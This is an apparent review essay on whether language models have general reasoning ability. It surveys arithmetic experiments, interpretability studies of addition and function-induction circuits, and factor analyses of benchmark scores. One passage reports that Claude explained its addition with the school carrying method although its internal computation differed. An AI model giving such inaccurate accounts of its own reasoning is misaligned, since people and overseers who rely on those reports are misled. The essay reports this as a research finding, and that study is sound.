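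Adding a few problems that contained a zero to the training set made a large difference. With 64 of them, a model first trained on English text got more than 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. A model that hadn't trained on English needed about twice as many of these problems to do equally well. The English text contained no arithmetic symbols, so the benefit came from something more general than practice at arithmetic. Zeng and colleagues call the added problems few-shot examples, but training on them changed the model's weights, which the examples in a few-shot prompt don't do.

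When the researchers left out other digits, the models had the most trouble with 0 and 9 and the least with digits in the middle. In base 8, the hardest were 0 and 7. The models may have been filling in a missing digit from its neighbors on both sides, which is harder at either end of the sequence. That would be generalization, but it wouldn't involve working out what a number means.

The failure is weaker evidence against general reasoning than it might seem. A person who had seen only 5+5=10 could perhaps infer from the way numbers are written that 0 means "none left over". But people used a symbol for an empty place long before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta first defined zero as a number in 628. If general reasoning requires the step from that symbol to the number, most people who ever lived might not meet the requirement. The models also had to answer without writing out any intermediate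 steps.

### Tracing answers to their sources

If an existing model's training text is public, researchers can study how the model's performance depends on that text. Razeghi and colleagues counted how often different numbers occur in the text used to train GPT-J and two smaller models, then compared the counts with the models' few-shot accuracy. GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24, the more frequent number, than by 23. On some tasks, the models were over 70 points more accurate with the most frequent tenth of numbers than with the least frequent tenth.

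Searching the training data for whole sums, as OpenAI did, could not have detected an effect like this, because a model that had never seen 24 × 37 could still have benefited from other text containing 24. GPT-4's scores in different number bases and GPT-J's endings for invented adjectives fit the same pattern.

The correlation doesn't prove that a number's frequency causes the higher accuracy, because frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and 24 has more factors than 23, which can make it easier to work with. But the gaps in accuracy are too large to dismiss and hard to reconcile with a model that had fully learned a method for multiplying. People also do better with numbers they have practiced, especially when they answer from memory. With long multiplication, however, 23 takes the same steps as 24, so they should do about equally well with both. GPT-J either had not learned such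 a method or could not carry it out reliably for less familiar numbers.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the particular documents behind an answer. They used influence functions, which estimate how much an answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. If f is the model's score for its answer and L(z) its loss on document z, the influence of z is

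−∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇ denotes the direction in which a small change of the weights increases a quantity fastest, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the final weights. A document has a large positive influence if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

They applied this to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and to 5 million documents from pretraining. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from question to question and often contained the answer. For problems such as finding the slope of a line, the same documents tended to be influential whatever the numbers were. These documents rarely contained the answer, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or code.

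This is good evidence against memorization, although the sample of 5 million documents is a small part of the training set and could have missed some that contain the answers. Students also learn the formula for a slope from a textbook and then apply it to new lines, so depending on instruction is not a sign that a model can't reason. But the finding doesn't favor general reasoning over narrow skills, because a model that had learned a separate procedure for each kind of problem would draw on the same documents.

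Procedures can also apply to far more problems than the examples that teach them. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) treat a piece of reasoning as a path through a network of small steps, where each step depends only on what came just before. They prove that if there are E possible steps, then on average E/ε random examples are enough to include every step of all but a fraction ε of the paths. For example, suppose a problem has 20 stages with 10 possible states at each, and any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are then 19 × 100 = 1,900 possible steps and 10²⁰ possible paths. By the theorem, 38,000 examples should contain all the steps needed for 95% of the paths.

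Transformers trained on artificial data behaved much as the theorem predicts. Some could reproduce over 95% of the paths after training on as little as a hundred-billionth of them. A model can therefore solve an enormous number of problems that nobody has written down by recombining steps it has seen, so solving them does not by itself show that it can work out new rules.

Nadgir and colleagues then disguised the steps by dividing each path into blocks and swapping the symbols in each block according to its own fixed set of swaps. The underlying steps were unchanged, so a learner that worked out the swaps would have needed few extra examples. The transformers needed many more, roughly as many as if each disguised step were new.

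## What inspection of the network shows

Two networks can compute the same answers in different ways, so tests of a model's answers don't fully show how it reached them. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the computation inside the network. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so this evidence comes from other models. The nearest substitute is GPT-J, which has a similar design but about a thirtieth as many weights.

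### Tracing a computation

A transformer is a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. For each token in the prompt it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list:

h_l = h_{l−1} + a_l + m_l.

Here h_l is the list after layer l. The term a_l comes from the layer's attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. The term m_l comes from the layer's neurons, which process the information already at a position. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

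Researchers can read and overwrite any of these numbers, which lets them test what each part of the network does. Suppose a model correctly continues "226 − 68 =" with 158. The researchers run it on a different prompt, "21 + 17 =", and save the output of one attention head. They then run the first prompt again, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, that head contributes to the calculation.

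Repeating this for every part reveals a circuit, a small set of heads and neurons that together do the computation a task requires. To check a circuit, researchers replace the activity of everything outside it with an average and see how well the model still performs:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing).

Each term is a score for the right answer, and "nothing" is the score when every part has its average activity. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone scores as well as the whole model.

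### How models add

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how four open models, including GPT-J, carry out the four basic arithmetic operations. In Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96. In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of its performance.

Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern in the problem. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes those numbers more probable. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule is enough to produce 158, but together they make it the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

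The researchers could sort 91% of the most important neurons into recognizable types. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

The skill developed gradually. Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, saved at many points during training. They found that the final set of neurons built up from one copy to the next, and they saw no sign that the model had used a different method earlier. This matters for the parsimony argument because training can assemble a bag of heuristics one rule at a time, with each new rule slightly improving the model's predictions.

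Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J and two other models, they found that the representation of a number a fits a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first term places the number on a line, and the others place it on four circles. Its position on the circle with T = 10 depends only on its last digit, like the hand of a clock with ten hours. A network can add by turning the hand. For 36 + 59, the 6 is six tenths of a turn and the 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5, the last digit of 95. On the circle with T = 100, turns of 0.36 and 0.59 add up to 0.95, which is the position of 95.

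When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads copy the representations of both to the final position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum, and the remaining layers convert that into an answer. To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's real activity for one number with the values their formula predicts. At its best, the replacement had about 86% of the effect of the real activity. But they could not find the step that combines the two numbers' angles, and the formula worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

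The two papers seem to disagree about whether these models have an algorithm for addition, although both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. This may be partly because they describe the models at different levels. A neuron that reads the ten-hour clock will respond to every sum that ends in 5, and Nikankin and colleagues would count that as a heuristic. Both papers describe mechanisms that are specific to numbers.

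Anthropic's researchers found a combination of rough and exact methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a stand-in for the model's neurons out of 30 million "features", units that more often correspond to something a person can recognize. Because the stand-in only approximates the model, they tested what they found by suppressing or replacing features in the real one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how Claude adds 36 and 59:

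1. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On a parallel path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and this activates one for "the sum ends in 5".
3. The two results combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, the closest to 92 is 95.

In this procedure, the rough path supplies the tens digit and the exact path supplies the last digit, without carrying a 1. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, Claude answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Yet when they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including the carried 1. A model's explanation of its answer is therefore poor evidence of how it computed the answer.

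These findings suggest that models do ordinary addition with narrow skills rather than by general reasoning or by recalling whole sums. They may also help explain why GPT-3's accuracy fell so steeply on longer numbers, since rules about the size and last digit of two-digit numbers need not work for five-digit ones. But they are weak evidence that a model has no general reasoning ability. Most adults remember that 6 + 9 is 15 rather than working it out from first principles, and a model with a general ability would have no more reason to use it on such a familiar problem.

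Claude's addition skill is also less isolated than a list of separate skills would suggest. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in many texts that do not look like sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, and Claude correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as in (4 + 5) × 3. The skill is still only addition, but the network can use it in many contexts.

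### Adding one to every sum

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) traced what happens when the rules of addition change, using the simplest of the fake arithmetics, in which every answer is one too high. Six open models with 7 to 14 billion weights could all do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples. Two were nearly perfect after eight examples. The right answer never appeared among the example answers, so the models could not succeed by copying it.

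To find the parts responsible for the extra one, the researchers compared two prompts:

> 1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=?
> 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?

They ran the model on the altered prompt while giving selected parts the activity they had on the ordinary prompt, and looked for attention heads whose replacement moved the answer from 7 back toward 6. In Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, they found 18 heads. According to their account, the heads work as follows:

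1. When the model reaches the equals sign in "1+1=", its earlier layers have already computed 2. The next token is 3. Eight "previous token" heads look back from the 3 to the equals sign and register the mismatch.
2. At the end of the new problem, "3+3=", the earlier layers have computed 6. Six "function induction" heads look back at the answers in the examples, pick up the record of the mismatch, and carry a plus-one function to the final position.
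3. Four "consolidation" heads in the last two layers draw the information together and finalize the output, which is 7.

The name "function induction" refers to induction heads, which were discovered earlier. If a text contains "Llama 0" and "Llama" comes up again, induction heads make "0" more probable by copying whatever followed last time. The circuit in Gemma has a similar structure, but it transfers an operation instead of a token.

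The clearest evidence comes from disabling the six function induction heads. With 16 examples and single-digit numbers, Gemma got 86% of the altered sums right. When Ye and colleagues replaced the six heads' activity with their activity from the ordinary prompt, Gemma got 0% right by the altered rule and 100% right by the ordinary one. Disabling six random heads had little effect. The added step is therefore separable from the model's normal skill at addition, which the model had been using all along.

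Transplanting the heads' output gave further evidence. Given the prompt "2=2, 3=", a model normally continues with 3. When the researchers added the function induction heads' output from altered addition, along with the output of three weaker heads, 4 became more probable. Each head supplies only part of the function, and their combined output amounts to adding one. For a starting number x, one head makes x + 1 more probable, another favors all the digits above x, and others suppress x or x − 1.

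### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues then tested Gemma on tasks that share only the idea of a shift. In one, every sum was two too high. In another, the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, so B became C. The others were a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet and addition in base 8. Disabling the same six heads lowered Gemma's accuracy on the altered version of every task and made the ordinary answers more common. Some accuracy remained on the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other parts of the network must contribute to those two tasks.

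The result suggests that the model's skills are not entirely separate. A question from a school subject and a letter cipher have little in common with a sum, but the network uses some of the same components to handle the unexpected part of each.

The results for base 8 show how limited the machinery is. An easy way to add two-digit numbers in base 8 is to add them as usual and then correct the answer. If the last digits add up to less than eight, there is nothing to correct. If they add up to eight or more, the answer needs another 2, so 13 + 35 becomes 50 instead of 48. (This assumes that the left column does not carry.) The researchers tested Gemma on 100 prompts of each kind, with 32 examples in each:

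| Last digits add up to | Example in base 8 | Gave the ordinary answer | Made the right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 93% | None needed |
| 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 68% | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 83% | 14% |

Gemma sometimes added the 2 but mostly failed to learn when to add it. This would be hard to see from the overall score, because 56% of such sums have the same answer in base 8 as in ordinary arithmetic if the last digits are random. At the rates in the table, Gemma would get about 59% right, only slightly more than a model that ignored the change of base. GPT-4 must have used a better method to get 82% in base 8.

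The off-by-one result suggests that the model learns the task rather than just recognizing it, because it gets the size of the shift from the prompt. But choosing among the five shifts from −2 to +2 takes only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. A general reasoner should also be able to apply the shift conditionally, such as "only when the last digits add up to eight or more", and Gemma usually could not.

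Whether GPT-3 had a mechanism of this kind is an open question. Ye and colleagues found similar circuits in three other models. The oldest, Llama-2 7B from 2023, got only 6% of the altered single-digit sums right. Its function induction heads produced an effect closer to adding two than adding one, as if the mechanism had not fully formed. GPT-3 was three years older but had 25 times as many weights.

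### Function vectors

The function induction heads resemble something that two research groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had reported in 2023. They studied prompts such as "France: Paris, Australia:", where the examples indicate that the task is to name a capital. A small number of attention heads turn the examples into a function vector, a single list of numbers that represents the task, and carry it to the final position. Researchers can save this list, v, and add it to the network's activity on a prompt that contains no examples:

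h′ = h + v.

The model then tends to perform the task anyway, and might continue "Japan:" with "Tokyo".

Function vectors are close to what we would expect if the task-recognition account were right. Once the network has formed the vector, it can perform the task without the examples, much as a Bayesian predictor can once it has identified the task. The vector contains no list of capitals, so it works only if the network has already learned them. For tasks like this one, the finding favors the view that the model has a collection of learned skills and an efficient way of selecting among them.

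Attention heads also carry the plus-one function to the final position, but they differ from the function-vector heads. In Llama-2 7B, Ye and colleagues found the plus-one heads in layers 29 to 31, while the ten strongest function-vector heads are all before layer 20. The researchers suspect that both sets belong to one broader mechanism, in which late heads handle the later steps of a task. If so, the network does more than select a stored task, because it can select an addition skill and then follow it with a second step that the prompt supplies.

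### Rules that apply to any symbols

A general reasoner also needs to separate a rule from the things it applies to. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reported evidence that a language model does this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One of them, Taylor Webb, had earlier argued that GPT-3 could solve analogies. The team gave an open Llama model with 70 billion weights short sequences of words that follow an abstract pattern, such as ABA in "dog, cup, dog", where the third word repeats the first. After some examples, the model had to complete a sequence of new words, such as "lamp, tree".

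Swapping activity between prompts revealed three kinds of attention head. "Symbol abstraction" heads in the early layers mark each word by its role, so that "lamp" becomes an A and "tree" a B. "Symbolic induction" heads in the middle layers use the earlier sequences to predict that another A comes next. "Retrieval" heads in the later layers then find the word that currently has role A, and the model outputs "lamp".

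This is the finding that most favors the general-reasoning hypothesis. The pattern does not depend on what the words mean, so a network with such a mechanism can apply it to words it has never seen together. The mechanism may also help explain GPT-4's results on Webb's digit matrices, which hardly changed when symbols replaced the digits but got worse when the blank moved. But ABA is a very simple rule that depends only on which items match and their order.

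### Between narrow skills and general reasoning

The original choice between many narrow skills and one general ability may be too coarse. These studies mostly find parts that the network can reuse and combine. The function induction heads, for example, work for several families of tasks, so they are broader than a narrow skill. But they are still far from general reasoning, because every task in which they are known to help involves a shift.

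A network that can combine its parts can do more tasks than one with the same number of separate skills. If it can do 20 familiar tasks and follow any of them with one of five shifts, it can do 100 things with 25 parts. By the description-length measure, this could be a shorter explanation of its successes than either 100 separate skills or a fully general reasoner. But such a network would fail abruptly when a task required a part it lacked or a combination it could not make.

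The order of the layers is one limit on combination. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes how networks compute an intermediate result in earlier layers and use it in later ones. Lindsey and colleagues saw this when Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Texas became active at an intermediate step, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

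If the network computes an intermediate result in too late a layer, there may be no layers left to use it. In some such cases, researchers corrected the answer by feeding the activity of a later layer back into an earlier one. The network had the parts it needed but ran out of layers in which to apply them. Pan and colleagues also report that models often skip the intermediate step and rely on a direct association between the question and the answer. In one study, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts.

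A model that writes out its working is much less constrained by its number of layers, because everything it writes passes through all of them again as it produces the next token. The same parts could therefore support far longer chains of reasoning in a reasoning model than in GPT-3, so an improvement in reasoning after 2020 need not mean that networks acquired an entirely new kind of ability.

### How complete these explanations are

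Even the best accounts leave a good deal unexplained. In the off-by-one study, Gemma's preference for the ordinary answer over the altered one was 7.17 with ordinary examples and −1.26 with altered ones, on the scale the model uses before it computes probabilities. The circuit of 18 heads, working without the other heads on the altered examples, gave 0.56. It therefore accounts for

(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 78.4%

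of the change. That is a large share, but because 0.56 is above zero, the circuit alone would on average still slightly favor the ordinary answer. Ye and colleagues raised the figure to 89% by adding six more heads, two of which fit none of the three groups. Nor do they fully understand the consolidation heads, whose combined effect works against the plus-one function.

The cases where inspection succeeds are also a biased sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw a small fraction of what the model was doing. Researchers tend to choose tasks with short answers and rules they already understand, so they are more likely to find small, specific mechanisms than a large general one. Nobody knows what the circuit for a general reasoning ability would look like, so not having found one is weak evidence that it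 doesn't exist.

Researchers' labels for features can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. The labels in the addition studies are easier to check, because researchers can run all 10,000 two-digit sums and see which ones activate a feature.

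In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open model with 32 billion weights have one main function, when positive and negative activity are counted separately. He based this on a preliminary audit. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but denies that researchers will soon solve interpretability because of it. Knowing what each neuron responds to would make circuits easier to find, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

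*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to narrower work that it can test on practical problems.

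## Whether scores on different tasks rise and fall together

Inspecting a network requires access to its weights, but test scores are available for hundreds of models. Psychologists have used people's test scores to argue about whether humans have a general intelligence for over a century. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on all of them.

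If success at arithmetic, analogies and coding depends on one ability, a language model with more of that ability should do better at all three. If each task depends on a separate skill, a model could be excellent at one and poor at the others.

### Extracting a common factor

A common factor is a single quantity, estimated from the scores, that accounts for much of the variation between test-takers on many tests at once. These are invented scores for four models:

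| Model | Arithmetic | Analogies | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 30 | 36.7 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 30 | 36.7 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 50 | 36.7 |

The correlation between any two tests is 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Principal component analysis, a standard method of extraction, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between models. Here the three tests get equal weights, so the first component is simply each model's average. If we use the averages to predict all twelve scores, the squared errors come to 11% of the total variation, so the component explains the other 89%. When k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the share explained is

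(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With three tests and r = 0.83, this is again 89%.

The whole effect comes from model A. Without it, the correlations become −0.5, because among the other three models, a model that is better at one test is worse at the rest. A common factor therefore describes the differences within a particular group of models, and the result can change with the group. The factor also can't reveal an ability that all the models have equally, since that ability would produce no differences between them.

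### Factors in language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported the first large study of this kind in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models, including GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction, together explained 82% of the variation. These factors were moderately correlated with each other.

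On a scale where 0 is the average of the 29 models, GPT-3 scored 0.69 for comprehension and −0.02 for reasoning. Text-davinci-003, a later version of the same listed size, scored 3.58 for reasoning. These scores are weak evidence that GPT-3's reasoning was unremarkable even for its time, because the label "reasoning" is loose. The two tests most closely related to that factor measure whether a model repeats popular misconceptions and whether it relies on social stereotypes. Questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, were much less closely related to it. With so few models, the three-factor description also fitted the data poorly.

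Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people. But nine of the 12 tests came from a single question bank, and two of those had a correlation of 0.99, so some of the correlation reflects similarity between the tests. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor general intelligence, partly because the models might have a great deal of learned expertise without being good at new problems.

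Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) also found, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, that a few components explain most of the variation in models' scores. Across 77 models and eight tests, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. Using these components, they could predict from weaker models' results how well GPT-4 would do at multi-step tasks.

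The most recent study, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), covers far more tests. It collects published scores for 84 models on 133 tests, though 77% of the possible scores are missing. Given a model's results on five well-chosen tests, its method predicts the model's other published scores with a median error of 3.9 percentage points. In groups of models and tests with no missing scores, the first component explained 78 to 90% of the variation, and the first two explained over 90%. Some of these groups contain only six or seven models, which makes a high percentage easier to reach, but the accurate predictions independently support the same pattern.

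### What a single score leaves out

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The underlying idea is an S-shaped curve,

score of model m on test b ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the test's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50%. If models had entirely unrelated strengths, no choice of C_m would fit their scores well.

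Tests mostly agree about which models are better. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, with 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones. A coding test therefore predicts a model's ranking in mathematics nearly as well as another mathematics test does. But Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above GPT-2.

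Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second component, weaker than the first, which explained about half the variation. Models that scored high on this second component were good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their overall level would suggest. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The statistical evidence for this component was borderline, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos found something similar with different data. Their second component has competition mathematics at one end and several coding tests at the other, and four of the five models nearest the coding end are Claude models.

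Epoch AI now also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude's advantage in software has lasted through most generations, but its disadvantage in mathematics may be shrinking. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within one point of the general index. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model strong in only one field can get a low general score.

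Another approach is to describe what the tests demand before measuring ability. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between studies that find one factor and those that find three partly to their tests, noting that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for people. In 2025 Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rated individual questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science each one demands. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a factor score, this level doesn't change when other models join the sample. These ability scores can show that a model handles difficult logic but not difficult spatial problems, though they can't show whether one mechanism produces all its successes in logic.

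### Thomson's objection

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose that the mind has many small, independent abilities and that every test draws on a large sample of them. Two tests will then be correlated because their samples overlap. If all the small abilities vary equally and count equally, the correlation is

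r = n₁₂ / √(n₁ n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of abilities that the two tests use and n₁₂ is the number they share.

Scores on different tests can rise and fall together without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small abilities and each test uses 70 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 49, so their correlation will be about 49/70, or 0.7. With 12 such tests, the first component explains (1 + 11 × 0.7) / 12, or about 73% of the variation, which is more than Ilić and Gignac found.

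For a language model, the small abilities might include understanding an English question, keeping to the required answer format and copying a name from earlier in the prompt. Almost every test requires these abilities. The parts researchers have found inside networks, such as attention heads that work in several tasks, would also fit Thomson's account.

However, 70% is a large overlap for tests as different as arithmetic and history. If nearly every task uses the same large set of abilities, that set begins to resemble a general ability. It might lack the capacity to deal with an unfamiliar rule, which ordinary tests rarely measure.

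Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies Thomson's distinction between a statistical pattern and its cause to language models. Scores correlate across the models he considers partly because developers give some models much more computing power and training text than others, which improves many skills at once. Thomson's example doesn't need this cause. Similarly, children with more schooling know more French and more chemistry, but nobody infers that one ability produces both.

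Suppose that the scale of training accounts for 60% of the variation in each of 12 skills, and that the rest of the variation is independent from skill to skill. Even if the skills share no part of the network, any two of them will have a correlation of 0.6, and the first principal component will explain (1 + 11 × 0.6) / 12, or 63%, of the total variation.

### Comparing models of the same size

If scale produces the correlations, they should disappear among models trained at the same scale. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, came closest to testing this, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks. He predicted each score from the model's number of weights and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement but far from all of it. The remaining correlation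 is about as high as the one usually found between people's scores on different tasks.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size, but his evidence is weaker than it first appears. Size, measured by the number of weights, accounted for only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When he added size to his statistical model and replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But using the curves without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%).

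The number of weights is also a poor measure of training. Two models with 7 billion weights can differ greatly in how much text they learned from, how good that text was, and how much their developers prepared them for the tests. Any of these differences could produce the remaining correlation without a general ability.

Other studies support a large role for scale but don't establish how large it is. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of weights, which corresponds to 29% of its variation. Ruan and colleagues looked within families of models, whose members differ in size but share a training method. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power, which accounted for over 90% of its variation. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five tests,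 the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%.

None of these studies compares models that match in size, training text and method. Even if one did, the models would differ so little that there would be few correlations to measure. It would be more informative to change one part of a model's training and see which abilities change with it.

### Uneven performance

People also disagree about what uneven scores mean. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that GPT-3's ability to predict text improved smoothly with size, but its few-shot scores did not. On many tasks, including most of the reading tests, the gains had nearly stopped by the largest model, well short of what smaller models achieved after training on the task. On others, the scores varied too erratically to show a trend, and GPT-3 remained poor at common-sense physics at every size. Nostalgebraist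 took this variation across tasks as a reason to doubt that the network was a very generic reasoner.

The commenter dxu replied that a flat line could mean either that the network was unsuited to a task or that it was still too small. To support the second possibility, dxu listed eight kinds of task where performance seemed to jump once the network reached a certain size, including arithmetic, one of the word-scrambling tasks and several tests of language understanding. dxu therefore counted the spread as evidence of generality. nostalgebraist at first thought dxu might have a point, but decided after rechecking the graphs that many of the jumps were noise.

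Each was right about some of the tasks. CommitmentBank, one of the tests on dxu's list, had only 56 questions in the set used for these graphs, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The arithmetic tests had 2,000 problems each, so the standard error there is about 1 point. The jump in two-digit addition from about half right to all right is too large to be noise.

But real jumps favor general reasoning less than dxu thought. In dxu's own list, the jumps begin at different model sizes, from about 1 billion weights for one reading test to more than 13 billion for some others. Separate skills that need different amounts of room in the network would produce this pattern, but so would a single ability that grows steadily, if some tasks require more of it than others. The spread in scores is equally ambiguous, because tests differ in difficulty and some of GPT-3's failures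 came from the prompt. Another commenter noted that someone had closed half the gap on one of nostalgebraist's flat tasks just by changing the prompt.

Krakauer argues that more recent models have become more specialized. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models appeared. But the later group has only four models, and stronger models also get similarly high scores on older tests, which by itself weakens correlations. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a single sample, the first component's share never fell below 90%.

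He also removed the first component from the scores on five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as evidence of specialization beneath the general factor. But a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests that count about equally, this alone produces an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even if only noise is left in the scores. The remaining positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics scores were still positively correlated with graduate-level science scores, and grade-school mathematics scores with coding scores.

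Tasks that differ more from the usual benchmarks give better evidence of unevenness. A person who would fail a graduate-level science test could still have beaten o3 on ARC-AGI-2. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better with experience, and reported that they struggle to do so. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, EBR-bench tests something more central to general intelligence than most of the tests behind the common factors do.

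### Does training in one subject improve others?

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the dominant first component. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers improve performance on all of them by improving that ability. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Both explanations predict nearly the same benchmark scores.

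The contingent explanation fits the models of 2026 better than it fits GPT-3, because GPT-3's developers did not work on each skill in turn. But GPT-3 could still have learned separate skills from its broad training text.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their developers had not prepared them for, to see whether the general factor still predicts the results. But outsiders can't be sure which tasks those are. A more direct test is to train a model in one area and measure the effect on others. If the training improves a general ability, scores should also rise on unrelated tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

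Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 open models that developers had trained further for reasoning. In most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning improved the model well beyond mathematics, but training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks.

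A model with wholly separate skills would not show this transfer, but the transfer doesn't require a general reasoning ability. Practice at mathematics can teach a model to write out more of its steps and check them, and these habits help with many problems the model already has the knowledge to solve. Thomson's objection applies here too, because training can improve a few small abilities that many tasks share.

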